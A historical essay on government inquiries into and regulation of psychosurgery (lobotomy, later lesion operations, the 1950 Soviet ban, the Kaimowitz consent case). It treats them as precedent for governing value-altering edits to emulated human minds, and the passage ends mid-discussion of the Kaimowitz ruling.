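# Government inquiries and regulation of psychosurgery as precedent for governing edits to emulated minds

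## What psychosurgery is and what editing an emulated mind would mean

Psychosurgery is brain surgery done mainly to change emotion, thought or behaviour. Its best-known form is the lobotomy, or leucotomy, in which surgeons cut connections of the frontal lobes. Tens of thousands of psychiatric patients underwent it in the middle of the twentieth century. Smaller operations replaced it, and some hospitals still offer them for severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) that no other treatment has relieved. Since 1950 governments have banned psychosurgery, investigated it, put it under review boards and, in a few countries, compensated people it harmed.

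If software could one day copy a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as its owner did, whoever controlled the computer could also change what the copied person wanted or believed. No government has yet had to decide when to permit that. Legislators, judges and commissions have argued for decades over physical changes that doctors made to living brains in order to change minds, and their decisions are a natural place to look for guidance.

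### From lobotomy to small lesions

The Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt operated on six patients in 1888. He thought that separate regions of the cortex governed separate mental functions, and that cutting out a region with abnormal activity would cure the illness it caused. According to *The Co-evolution of Neuroimaging and Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, the operations took a few hours and he used a sharp spoon. He published the results in 1891 and claimed success in three of the six cases. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* recounts that colleagues abroad attacked the work so fiercely that it went no further.

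The idea returned in 1935, when the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began operating on psychiatric patients with the surgeon Almeida Lima. Moniz had heard a report that removing frontal tissue calmed monkeys and chimpanzees. At first they injected alcohol into the white matter, the nerve fibres that run beneath the cortex. Later, as *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes, they used a leucotome, a cutting instrument passed through small holes in the skull. Moniz's first series had 20 patients. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* (Mustroph, Cosgrove and Williams, 2022) reports that 14 of them improved substantially. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) gives a less favourable account, with 35% in full remission, 35% mildly better and 30% no better. Moniz reported no adverse events in 1937 and called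 the operation "always safe". He won a Nobel Prize in 1949.

Walter Freeman, a neurologist, and James Watts, a neurosurgeon, brought lobotomy to the United States in 1936. Six days after the operation, their first patient, Alice Hammatt, was agitated, disoriented and struggling with language, but the case was still considered a success. Freeman later promoted a quicker version performed through the eye socket. González, Rumià and colleagues (2026), in *From lobotomy to connectomics*, describe operations done outside the operating room, sometimes with no neurosurgeon present, and loose criteria for choosing patients.

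Nobody knows exactly how many people had lobotomies. The usual American figure, 40,000, comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which Congress created in 1974. Its findings appear in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). Doctors performed most of those operations in the ten years after 1945, when they were looking for a fast treatment for disturbed veterans. Freeman alone claimed to have performed or supervised psychosurgery on more than 3,500 people. González and colleagues estimate up to 60,000 procedures for this period.

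The results are even harder to establish. The largest early review, by Tooth and Newton, covered 10,365 operations between 1943 and 1954. Mustroph and colleagues cite it as finding that 70% of patients improved and 6% died. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in the English county of Devon, gives a lower figure for England and Wales over almost the same years, with somewhat more than 40% recovered or greatly improved. The improvement rates may differ because they use different thresholds for improvement. Neither rate accounts for what patients lost. The Devon history quotes a remark that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality", and *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists heavier losses, including apathy, loss of will, and trouble with planning and self-control. A patient who stopped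 shouting but also stopped wanting anything could still be counted as improved.

Lobotomy declined sharply by the late 1950s, as reports of its after-effects accumulated and antipsychotic drugs, beginning with chlorpromazine, gave hospitals another way to treat the same patients. Psychosurgery survived because surgeons had learned to target specific points in the brain. In 1947 Spiegel and Wycis introduced stereotaxy in humans, which uses a frame fixed to the skull to give each point in the brain a coordinate. By the 1960s surgeons believed they could relieve crippling symptoms at little risk by destroying a very small piece of tissue in the right place. These operations set off the public controversy of the early 1970s, which reached a Michigan court in 1973.

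### The operations that came after

Three lesion operations recur in the inquiries and statutes. One of them, cingulotomy, destroys part of the cingulate gyrus, a fold of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere that is involved in emotion and error detection. The surgeon Ballantine performed the first stereotactic version in 1962. In the version Mustroph and colleagues describe, the surgeon heats an electrode tip to 85°C for a minute, draws it back a centimetre and heats it again. This leaves a dead area about two centimetres tall and up to one centimetre wide in each hemisphere.

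Capsulotomy interrupts fibres that connect the prefrontal cortex with the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The fibres pass through a band called the anterior limb of the internal capsule. Jean Talairach described the operation in 1949, and surgeons have used it mostly for OCD and severe anxiety. They can burn the fibres with an electrode or damage them from outside the skull with focused gamma rays.

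Amygdalotomy destroys tissue in the amygdala, a structure that helps the brain detect threats and learn fear. Narabayashi introduced the stereotactic form in the 1960s, at first for aggressive patients who also had epilepsy or abnormal brain recordings. Other surgeons then extended it to aggression in general. *Deep brain stimulation of the basolateral amygdala* reports that more than a thousand patients have had the operation, with reported improvement ranging from 33% to 100%. Such a wide range suggests that surgeons measured improvement differently. A later review, *The amygdala as a therapeutic target for aggressive and disruptive behaviors*, found that about three-quarters of patients behaved better, though some studies also reported patients who did not change or got worse. Less aggression also partly benefits other people, so this is the operation where the patient's interest and the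 institution's are easiest to confuse.

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them under the skin to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. The treatment does not deliberately destroy tissue, and doctors can adjust the current or switch it off. A Belgian group led by Nuttin reported the first use for OCD in 1999. The stimulation is reversible, as people often say of DBS, but the surgery is less so. González and colleagues give a bleeding rate of about 1.5% per electrode and an infection rate of roughly 5%.

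Whether DBS counts as psychosurgery depends on the law. Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, compared statutes from several continents and found that most definitions specify which techniques are covered, for which purposes, and which conditions, such as epilepsy, are exempt. Ontario's definition includes electrodes that stay in the brain. Oregon's covers only operations that destroy tissue or leave an irreversible lesion, so it excludes DBS. The National Commission also included electrodes. Congress had given it a definition that covered surgery on diseased tissue only if changing behaviour or emotion was the "sole" object. The Commission changed "sole" to "primary" so that a surgeon could not escape review by naming a second, minor purpose.

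### Consent, capacity and proxies

Almost every rule about psychosurgery starts from informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the phrase to mean consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. The Wayne County Circuit Court used a similar standard in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), a case about experimental brain surgery on a confined man. According to *The Devil's Advocate*, the court ruled that valid consent depended on competency, knowledge and voluntariness.

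Each element can fail while the other two hold. A severely delusional patient may hear an accurate account of an operation and be under no pressure, yet be unable to weigh what he has heard. A clear-headed patient may freely agree to a procedure whose effects are unknown or have been misdescribed by the surgeon. A patient who fully understands the procedure may agree only because refusing seems likely to mean more years in a locked ward.

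Consent matters for more than one reason, and the reasons sometimes conflict. It protects patients, who usually know their own good better than an ambitious surgeon does. It also respects their autonomy, their claim to govern their own lives even when they choose badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving transfusion. Protecting the patient's health would favour the transfusion, but respect for autonomy forbids it. The same conflict recurs in psychosurgery law. A board that blocks an operation on a competent patient who wants it is putting protection first, and needs an argument for doing so.

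Capacity is the ability to understand and decide about a particular treatment, so a general finding about the person does not settle it. California's statutes of the 1970s made explicit that someone under guardianship might still have the capacity to consent to psychosurgery, that someone the law otherwise treated as competent might lack it, and that a psychiatric diagnosis alone was not proof either way.

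Proxy consent is consent given by a guardian or relative for a person who lacks capacity. Oregon accepted it for psychosurgery, but California refused it, so a person who could not consent could not have the operation. The refusal reflects a worry, which the National Commission recorded, that the surgery may benefit the caretaker or society rather than the patient. However, a flat ban on proxy consent leaves the most severely ill without a treatment that might help them.

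Consent to psychosurgery raises a difficulty that consent to an appendectomy does not, because the surgeon operates on the brain, which the patient uses to decide. Some critics at the time of the Commission's inquiry argued that nobody could properly agree to a permanent alteration of the seat of the self. The philosopher Robert Neville disagreed, arguing that psychoanalysis changes people more profoundly, at the heart of their character, and that psychoactive drugs change far more people. He granted that surgery seems more drastic in its directness, more variable in its outcomes, and irreversible because it destroys tissue. His argument is a good reply to the view that surgery is unique in reaching the self, but it leaves open how much weight irreversibility should carry on its own.

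### Emulated people and edits to their values

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes it as copying the function of a biological nervous system into software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word emulation for a model that produces the right behaviour by the same internal causes as the original, as opposed to a simulation, which only matches the outputs.

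Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

An emulated person is a person who exists as a running whole brain emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect an emulated person to have sensations, a sense of identity and potentially a claim to human rights. They assume that emulation is feasible and will happen, and they leave disputes about consciousness and personal identity to others. They also expect competing companies to run the emulation platforms. The operator is whoever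 controls the computers on which an emulated person runs, whether a company, a hospital, a state or conceivably the emulated person.

No emulated human exists, so any claim about emulated people is an argument by analogy. Researchers have mapped only about one cubic millimetre of human brain in enough detail to see individual connections, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) puts a human emulation a few decades away.

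A value-altering edit deliberately changes what an emulated person wants, cares about or believes to be right. Suppose a company runs an emulated accountant called Ana, who does excellent work and stops every evening to write to her daughter. An engineer weakens the connections that sustain her attachment to her daughter. Ana still remembers her daughter and can do everything she could do before, but she no longer minds whether they speak, and she spends her evenings on more accounts. If asked, she may well say she is content with the change.

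Running Ana's program faster would not be a value-altering edit, and neither would an accident in copying her brain. Linssen and Koene point out that missed connections in a brain scan could erase or distort memories, which might harm a person badly. But an engineer who later deliberately restored a lost affection would be making a value-altering edit, even if the motive was kind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that an emulated human could modify their own program, so people could also make such edits to themselves.

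Most legal definitions of psychosurgery depend on the surgeon's purpose, whereas this definition of a value-altering edit depends on what a deliberate change does. If the engineer had set out to improve Ana's concentration and the edit also caused her to lose interest in her daughter, a "primary purpose" test might not cover it. A test of effects would, but it would also cover many changes that nobody would think of as tampering with values. One statute does concern the content of a person's convictions. Chandler and colleagues note that Utah makes it a crime to give psychiatric treatment, including lobotomy, in order to change someone's belief about or faith in God.

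### Five questions for any set of rules

The laws that Chandler and colleagues compared cover much the same issues across countries: the law's scope, the procedures and patients it rules out, independent approval, and data collection. Governments that later compensated lobotomy patients also had to decide what the state owed to people already harmed. We can use these five issues to assess any system for governing psychosurgery and any proposal for governing edits.

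- What is covered? A rule about destroying tissue misses stimulation, and a rule about brain tissue of any kind misses Ana altogether.
- Who may consent? The answer settles whether a prisoner, a child or a person without capacity can have the procedure at all, and whether a guardian can agree for them. For an emulated person it also has to settle whether an operator could ever stand in as proxy.
- Who else must approve? Independent review means approval by people outside the treating team, and the candidates have included appointed doctors, mixed boards, tribunals and courts. They may check only that the consent is sound, or also whether the operation is a good idea.
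- What is recorded? Without a register of operations and results, a government is left with estimates like those for lobotomy, which differ by thousands of patients, and with outcome figures from the surgeons who operated.
- What happens after harm? A patient may need treatment, money, an official finding of fault, or all of these, and someone has to bring the claim. Ana, who no longer misses her daughter, would have no reason to bring one.

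## The Soviet ban on lobotomy in 1950

On 9 December 1950 Efim Smirnov, the Soviet health minister, banned prefrontal leucotomy as a treatment for mental illness. This was the first national ban on the operation. Moniz had won the Nobel Prize for it only the year before, and surgeons in Britain and the United States were still operating on thousands of patients.

### A last resort in crowded hospitals

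Russian surgeons had tried similar operations long before Moniz. Boleslav Lichterman's *On the History of Psychosurgery in Russia* (1993) describes three operations between 1906 and 1910 in which Ludvig Puusepp cut fibres in the frontal lobes to calm agitated patients. Puusepp thought doctors should be free to operate against the relatives' wishes if at least three of them judged it necessary to save the patient's life, since he could not see why a family would be more competent to decide than trained specialists.

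Soviet surgeons began using Moniz's operation in 1944, according to *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?* (Lichterman, 2006). Its most powerful advocate was Alexander Shmaryan, the health ministry's chief psychiatrist. *Воспоминания о профессоре Александре Соломоновиче Шмарьяне* (Likhterman, 2016), an admiring memoir, recounts that Shmaryan persuaded the neurosurgeon Boris Egorov to adopt it. Egorov became director of Moscow's neurosurgery institute in 1947, which gave the operation a base at a prestigious institution. Surgeons also performed it in Leningrad, Gorky, Kiev, Kharkov and distant Alma-Ata. Most patients had schizophrenia, and their doctors considered them incurable. Isaak Babchin in Leningrad reported 125 operations through the eye socket.

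Benjamin Zajicek's *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017) finds that Soviet psychiatrists defended leucotomy as a last resort. They argued that it made patients easier to manage in hospital and allowed some to go back to work. Hospital conditions made the first argument attractive. Zajicek (2019), in *The Psychopharmacological Revolution in the USSR*, reports that in 1949 the health minister found psychiatry in the worst condition of any part of the medical system. Five years later, a visitor to one hospital described 63 patients living in a room intended for 27. A quiet patient on such a ward was a relief to everyone else, but only the return to work bore on whether the patient was better off.

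### The case against the operation

The opponents had a different idea of mental illness. Dufaud (2015), in *Quel usage des thèses pavloviennes en médecine ?*, reconstructs the argument from Soviet archives. Shmaryan and his colleague Mikhail Gurevich belonged to the "brain pathology" school. Shmaryan traced psychosis to brain damage, and Gurevich traced it to a reversible fault at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Vasily Gilyarovsky, who directed the Institute of Psychiatry, held that psychosis was a disease of the whole organism, in which bodily and mental disturbances acted on each other.

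This mattered for surgery because cutting some of the brain's wiring might relieve an illness that lay in the wiring. But if the illness involved the whole body, the surgeon was injuring the brain without stopping the disease, and a calmer patient was little evidence that the operation had treated it. Zajicek identifies this as the opponents' main objection, since they gave the injury more weight than the change in behaviour.

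In February 1949 the leaders of the national society of neurologists and psychiatrists broadly favoured leucotomy. Gilyarovsky then led a health ministry inquiry at hospitals in Moscow, Leningrad and Gorky, and found that doctors were abusing the method and that some patients had suffered tragic consequences. When the society met again in June 1950, it asked doctors to reserve the operation for patients for whom every other treatment had failed, and called for more research into schizophrenia.

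Gilyarovsky was not a neutral inspector. He thought the shock therapies were too risky and violent, and he had developed a gentler treatment that used a weak electric current to induce sleep. But he disliked leucotomy for medical reasons, and he had gone into the hospitals to check whether he was right.

### From the clinic to Pravda

From 1947 the Communist Party campaigned against Western influence among scientists, and psychiatrists competing for posts and institutes began to use the campaign's slogans against each other. Gilyarovsky was one of the first targets. Anatoly Ivanov-Smolensky, a physiologist who wanted to rebuild psychiatry on Ivan Pavlov's work, reviewed Gilyarovsky's 1947 book and accused him of misunderstanding Pavlov and of citing so many foreigners that the book might "disorient the reader". Dufaud notes that this phrase usually signalled a political offence.

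Pavlov, famous for his experiments on conditioned reflexes in dogs, had died in 1936 and, as Boleslav Lichterman notes, never wrote about psychosurgery, so both supporters and opponents of leucotomy could claim his authority. In 1947 Shmaryan and the neurologist Nikolai Grashchenkov had hailed the new "active" treatments for psychosis, which included leucotomy, as a striking confirmation of Pavlov's ideas. The official interpretation had changed by the summer of 1950, when the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held a joint session to impose Pavlov's theory on physiology and medicine. Gilyarovsky told the session that leucotomy was anti-physiological and anti-Pavlovian.

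*Progress of Soviet Neuropathology and Psychiatry* (Grashchenkov, 1952), a report on the session, sets out the reasoning and survives in a CIA translation. Pavlov had removed the front halves of animals' cerebral hemispheres and found that the animals could no longer properly process touch or coordinate movement. He found similar deficits wherever he removed cortex. These results were a fair reason to expect damage from leucotomy, but they could not settle whether a person with severe schizophrenia would be worse off with the damage than without it.

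Party officials had meanwhile counted the Jewish researchers at the Central Institute of Psychiatry, where Shmaryan was a leading figure, and found 43 out of 65. The count appears in a memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, quoted in *Из публикаций трудных лет советской психиатрии* (Aleksandrovsky, 2023), a collection of documents from these years. To "improve" the situation, the ministry had already removed Shmaryan as chief psychiatrist and was arranging to move other specialists out of Moscow. The quoted passages concern staffing and do not mention leucotomy.

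In November 1950 two provincial doctors sent a letter titled "Against one pseudoscientific method of treatment" to Pravda, the party newspaper. They called leucotomy an example of the impotence of bourgeois medicine. Leonid Likhterman dates the letter to 29 November and notes that the ministry's Scientific Medical Council met to discuss it the next day. He takes this as proof that officials had staged the affair. In Dufaud's account, the newspaper passed the letter to the ministry, which then called a meeting. If so, the ministry may have had longer than a day to prepare.

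There are also two versions of a story about a party official's son. In 1993 Boleslav Lichterman reported a witness's claim that a senior official had provoked the ban because his son had undergone leucotomy against the father's will. In Leonid Likhterman's version, which is almost the reverse, Egorov operated on the violent son of a very senior official, the young man became calm and orderly, and the success won leucotomy some support among powerful officials. Neither man names the official, so the story explains little about the ban.

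### The decree and the evidence behind it

The transcript of the council meeting on 30 November survives, and Boleslav Lichterman and Dufaud both describe it. The neurosurgeons supported leucotomy, while the psychiatrists were divided. Supporters said that the number of hopeless chronic patients was growing and that doctors had nothing else to offer them. Critics compared the results to the ideas of American imperialists "looking for robots". Shmaryan replied that schizophrenia had existed under feudalism and capitalism, and that, to his great regret, the country was entering communism without having defeated it.

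The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Gilyarovsky, relying on his inquiry, said there was no proof that the operation helped people with schizophrenia and that it had done some of them irreparable damage. Yuri Rozinsky, a psychiatrist who had performed a hundred leucotomies, answered that thirty of his patients had improved. He added that leucotomy, unlike insulin comas or prolonged drugged sleep, did not kill patients, and that it injured the brain no more than years of schizophrenia would. Another psychiatrist, Aram Galachyan, called Rozinsky's evidence a gross falsification.

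Rozinsky's claim about deaths is hard to believe, since the large British review recorded patients who died from the operation. Even if all his figures were right, seventy patients in a hundred would have received a permanent brain injury and shown no improvement. Some of the other thirty might have improved without surgery, and neither man seems to have offered a comparison with similar patients who had no operation. Grashchenkov conceded that psychiatrists had recommended leucotomy widely before anyone had clear findings for or against it, and without careful neurological examinations of the patients.

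Nine days after the meeting Smirnov signed Order No. 1003. In Boleslav Lichterman's translation, the order gives these grounds:

- Doctors had introduced leucotomy without an adequate theoretical basis or clinical trials.
- A study of its long-term results had shown "no advantages compared to other treatment modalities".
- It caused irreversible changes in the brain that made further treatment impossible.
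- It contradicted the basic principles of Pavlov's physiological theory.

The first complaint was accurate, and Grashchenkov had made much the same one. The second went further than the evidence, because the operation had been in Soviet use for only six years and the council had just heard psychiatrists dispute its results. Boleslav Lichterman reports that follow-up studies appeared only in the early 1960s, and he thinks they were meant to justify the ban. One found no clinical improvement in any of 41 patients, although the literature also described patients who had lost their agitation and adapted well. The explanation given was that "the effect is achieved by the price of defect". In the other study, hallucinations disappeared or faded after surgery but returned several years later.

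Smirnov ordered regional health officials to enforce the prohibition and put one official in charge of checking that they did. His order did not mention consent or make any provision for people who had already had the operation.

### An ethical success or a by-product of a purge

Smirnov's strongest argument was that lobotomy is irreversible, and it did not depend on Pavlov's theories. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Oserezki developed this argument at a mental health congress in Vienna in August 1953, according to William Laurence's New York Times report, *Lobotomy banned in Soviet as Cruel* (1953). Oserezki argued that the operation deprived patients of any hope of benefiting from later discoveries. Making someone apathetic enough to send home might free a hospital bed, he said, "but what about the patient?" TIME's *Pavlov Rides Again* treated his speech as the Soviet line from doctors who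 followed Pavlov "sheeplike". But many of the European and American psychiatrists at the congress were inclined to agree with him.

Events soon supported his point about later discoveries. In October 1954, psychiatrists at a Moscow hospital began testing chlorpromazine. It often calmed agitated patients quickly, and doctors could stop it if it failed or caused problems. Patients whom the ban had spared from lobotomy in 1951 could try the drug with their frontal lobes intact.

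Enthusiasm for lobotomy persisted outside the Soviet Union. *Nova iskustva u hirurškom lečenju duševnih bolesnika* (1953), a paper from Belgrade, reported that leucotomy had made almost two-thirds of patients fit for life outside hospital, and urged the greatest efforts to continue. Yugoslavia was also communist, but it had broken with Stalin in 1948. There were doubts in the West too. Scientific American had published *Prefrontal Lobotomy* (1950), subtitled "Analysis and Warning", ten months before the ban. Western doctors could keep operating despite such criticism because no ministry stopped them.

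There is a real case for calling the ban an ethical success, but the sequence of events weakens it. In June 1950 the psychiatrists' own society knew what Gilyarovsky had found and asked for restrictions. In December the ministry banned the operation completely. None of the historians reports a new study in between, but the politics had changed. The academies had made Pavlov's teachings compulsory, and the party was removing Jewish psychiatrists from their posts.

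The order named three professors as responsible for introducing leucotomy: Shmaryan, Mikhail Goldenberg and Raisa Golant. Boleslav Lichterman observes that all three names are Jewish. The order did not name Egorov, who had performed the operation and directed the institute where it flourished, and who later wrote the entry on leucotomy for a Soviet medical encyclopedia. It may have named the three because they were the psychiatrists who promoted the method. But after the ban the authorities used leucotomy as a pretext to dismiss several leading Jewish psychiatrists and neurosurgeons, and they broke up Shmaryan's research group. When Leonid Likhterman saw Shmaryan lecture in 1957, a stroke had left Shmaryan half-paralysed, and he told the audience that he was no longer the Shmaryan they had hoped to hear.

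Speakers also attacked Gilyarovsky, who had been right about leucotomy, at a meeting of more than 1,800 people in October 1951. They considered his errors as harmful as those of the brain pathology school. After the purge, treatment by prolonged sleep flourished. Pavlov had thought it might repair exhausted brain cells, and his followers promoted it as confidently as they had condemned leucotomy. The main Soviet psychiatry journal published eighteen papers on it in 1953, and the country's most prominent Pavlovian psychiatrist proposed extending it to any bodily illness connected with nervous strain. After Stalin's death, chlorpromazine replaced sleep therapy, which disappeared from the journal.

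Historians differ over how much of this was political. Zajicek concludes that the party took over an existing conflict among psychiatrists and made it part of a campaign against Western influence. Dufaud considers his own explanation compatible with Zajicek's, but gives more weight to what the psychiatrists valued. Many of them turned to Pavlov because they hoped his physiology would make psychiatry as respectable as other branches of medicine.

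Politics explains the timing and severity of the ban better than ethics does. But the ban also had a medical basis, because Gilyarovsky had documented the harm before the party took an interest. As a precedent, it offers a sound argument about irreversible changes to the brain but a very poor procedure for acting on that argument. Shmaryan was already marked for removal, so better data would probably not have changed the outcome on 30 November, even if the operation had deserved to continue.

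### The return of surgery

Smirnov's order banned only prefrontal leucotomy, and only as a treatment for neuropsychiatric disorders. Read literally, it left surgeons free to destroy tissue elsewhere in the brain, but they treated it as much broader. Psychosurgery stopped for more than thirty years, apart from occasional operations for pain or epilepsy that might have counted as psychosurgery. In the early 1970s a dissertation mentioned that destroying part of the thalamus reduced the emotional side of intractable pain. This caused a long argument at Moscow's neurosurgery institute, because such an effect seemed to contradict the order.

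The revival began in 1982, when four Soviet neurosurgeons, led by Andrei Romodanov, published a journal article reviewing foreign reports of stereotactic operations for psychiatric disorders, to make the subject respectable again. By the early 1990s doctors at the Institute of Experimental Medicine in St Petersburg were performing cingulotomies for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2016 Leonid Likhterman wrote that psychosurgery had good prospects in Russia, provided surgeons did not rush to use it on "social pathology".

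## Kaimowitz and consent under confinement, 1967 to 1973

Smirnov's ban on lobotomy had not mentioned consent, but consent became the central legal question in the United States, because the operations that most alarmed the public in the early 1970s were those doctors wanted to perform on people in prisons and locked hospitals. According to Gold's law review comment, written soon after the ruling, *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a 1973 Michigan case, was the country's first legal challenge to psychosurgery.

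### Riots, prisons and brain surgery

After the Detroit riot of 1967, two neurosurgeons, Vernon Mark and William Sweet, and a psychiatrist, Frank Ervin, wrote a letter to the Journal of the American Medical Association. They observed that only a small number of slum residents had rioted, and that fewer still had set fires or shot at people. They asked why most residents had stayed out of the riots if slum conditions alone caused them. They suspected "brain dysfunction" in the violent minority and called for research to find and treat people with "low violence thresholds" before those people caused further tragedies.

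The inference is weak. Neighbours differ in age, temperament, work and what the police have done to them, so one rioting while another stays at home is no evidence about anyone's brain. In *Violence Center*, an article in an activist science magazine, Huebner and Kupers (1974) added that the police had done nearly all the killing. The passages critics quoted from the letter call for treatment without mentioning surgery, but the group was already operating on violent patients. Within weeks, the same journal ran a news item describing one of the group's operations and repeating the group's proposal about the riots.

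The idea attracted public money. *Psychosurgery for Political Purposes* (Breggin, 1975) reports that in 1970 Congress directed the National Institute of Mental Health to award the group $500,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Mindbending Controversy* puts a 1971 grant from the Justice Department's crime agency at $188,000. Massachusetts General Hospital, where an internal committee had to approve outside grants, turned down the institute's money. The money went instead to the doctors' own private foundation, which became responsible for protecting the patients in its own research.

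Peter Breggin, a Washington psychiatrist, began his campaign against psychosurgery in late 1971 with several thousand dollars of his own, according to Reason's *Taking on the Mind Killers*. Ridgeway (1972) reported that in February 1972 a New Jersey congressman placed Breggin's study of the new psychosurgery in the Congressional Record. Breggin also followed up on Thomas R., an engineer whom Mark and Ervin had presented as cured of his rages. By Breggin's account, Thomas was psychotic, partly blind and terrified that surgeons would catch him and operate again. Thomas's mother sued the doctors for $2 million.

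Breggin's larger charge was that the surgeons and their government backers meant to suppress political dissent. Casey (2015) notes in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?*, a history of the controversy, that several government-sponsored investigations rebutted this charge. Ervin complained that critics had widely misinterpreted the 1967 letter. Breggin's criticism of the science had more support. A review by the federal neurological institute found little or no evidence linking brain disease to violence. Within two years, according to *Reason*, federal agencies had ended more than $1 million in grants to the Boston group.

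California's prisons gave the campaign its most concrete example. Breggin reports that the prison system carried out three psychosurgical operations on inmates in 1968. One was rated very successful and another moderately so, but lawyers who visited those two prisoners thought the surgery had severely damaged both. In 1971 the state's corrections department asked Langley Porter, a psychiatric institute in San Francisco, to operate on more inmates whom the department considered aggressive. In letters, the prison system and a hospital discussed paying for the first dozen operations, with preliminary examinations at Vacaville prison. The plan leaked to the press and the department shelved it, according to *This Date in UCSF History* (1974), a report in the campus newspaper Synapse.

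### The only suitable candidate

In January 1955 a Michigan court sent an 18-year-old to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Prosecutors had charged him with murdering a student nurse and then raping her at another state hospital, where he was a patient. The law then allowed the state to hold him at Ionia indefinitely without a trial. Michigan repealed that law in 1968 but kept holding him. In Kaimowitz, the Wayne County Circuit Court called him John Doe, although his real name, Louis Smith, came out during the case.

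In 1972 Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb of the Lafayette Clinic, a state psychiatric hospital in Detroit, proposed an experiment on 24 men with Doe's legal status. Some would take cyproterone acetate, a drug that suppresses male hormones, and the others would undergo surgery on the amygdala. Surgeons would first place fine wires in the brain, record its activity, and stimulate it with weak currents to see whether this set off rage or sexual impulses. They would destroy tissue only if they found an abnormality. The doctors wanted to learn which treatment could control male aggression in an institution and give the patient lasting relief from it. The state legislature voted $228,000 for the work.

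In August 1972 Rodin visited Mark in Boston and explained that he planned amygdalotomies on patients who did not have epilepsy. Rodin wrote to Gottlieb afterwards that Mark became "extremely concerned" and said they had no ethical right to do it. Rodin retorted that Mark's own book had misled them, and he went ahead with his plans despite the warning.

Doe was the only patient in the state system the doctors could find to operate on, and the case for operating on him was weak. His lawyers later listed the grounds as one crime eighteen years earlier, his reports of "undesirable emotional surges", and a somewhat abnormal recording from his scalp. Slovenko, a law professor who took part in the review of the project, states in *Psychosurgery* that Doe had shown no violent outbursts in all his years of confinement. Yet the consent form Doe signed on 27 October 1972 began with his failure to control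 his "outbursts of rage". It listed the risks of infection, bleeding, paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and possible death. It omitted apathy and blunted emotion, although doctors had known for decades that psychosurgery could cause them.

Doe's parents signed too. They later testified that they had agreed only to the wires and not to the destruction of tissue.

Rodin set up two three-member committees to review the plan. Three doctors judged the science, and a Catholic monsignor, an accountant and Slovenko judged whether Doe's consent was valid. Both committees approved. This was careful work by the standards of the time, with more independent review than most psychosurgery patients had. The surgeons planned to insert the wires on about 15 January 1973.

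### The lawsuit and Doe's change of mind

Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer, heard about the operation early that January. He belonged to the Medical Committee for Human Rights, an activist group that had also objected to surgery on California prisoners. He told the Detroit Free Press, which ran the front-page headline "Surgery May Cure — Or Kill — Rapist", and then sued on Doe's behalf without meeting or consulting him. Slovenko explains that the clinic chose not to challenge Kaimowitz's right to bring the case because it wanted a court to set standards that would protect researchers from ridicule and lawsuits.

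Doe still wanted the operation and said so on local television. On 12 January Slovenko asked him whether he would seek it if he were free. "Yes, if after testing this showed it would be of help," Doe answered. He did not think surgery alone would get him out, but he thought it "would be a step in obtaining my release".

Of the 23 other men at Ionia whom the researchers had considered, 13 wrote together to Kaimowitz that they preferred not to be asked. The defendants argued that the letter showed detained men could refuse, so their consent must mean something. The judges answered that nobody had shown how the letter came about or that any doctor had tried to recruit these men. Their answer was fair, because the 13 men had each other's support and were writing to a lawyer, and none of them had to say no to the doctor who might one day recommend his release.

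On 12 March, the first day of the trial, state mental health director Gordon Yudashkin withdrew permission for the experiment because of the publicity. The state then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the three judges disagreed because the clinic could revive the project. On 23 March they ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional. After hearing from him and from a psychiatrist who considered him a minimal risk, they ordered his release.

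Once free, Doe withdrew his consent. He told the court that he had agreed partly to show his doctors that he was cooperative. The judges took this, along with his January answers, as a sign of how confinement had affected his choice. Slovenko gives a second reason for the withdrawal. During the case, Doe had read articles and a book about psychosurgery and had become more aware of the risks. He gained his freedom and this knowledge within weeks of each other, so it is unclear how much each contributed to his change of mind. Either way, the consent that Slovenko's committee had approved was unsound.

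### Why the consent failed

On 10 July 1973 the court ruled on whether an adult detained by the state against his will, or his guardian, could give legally adequate consent to experimental brain surgery meant to improve behaviour. The court assumed that established treatments had failed and that the patient had a demonstrable physical abnormality in the brain. It used "psychosurgery" only for such experimental operations, so its ruling did not cover accepted surgery for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or tumours.

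The judges first weighed the operation itself, because they thought consent needed closer scrutiny as a procedure became more dangerous and less certain to help. Removing an appendix called for less scrutiny than experimental brain surgery. The evidence on amygdalotomy was poor, and nearly every witness said doctors knew little about how the amygdala affected behaviour. Surgery there could worsen rage as well as calm it, and all the witnesses agreed that it could not guarantee that a dangerously violent person would be fit to return to the community.

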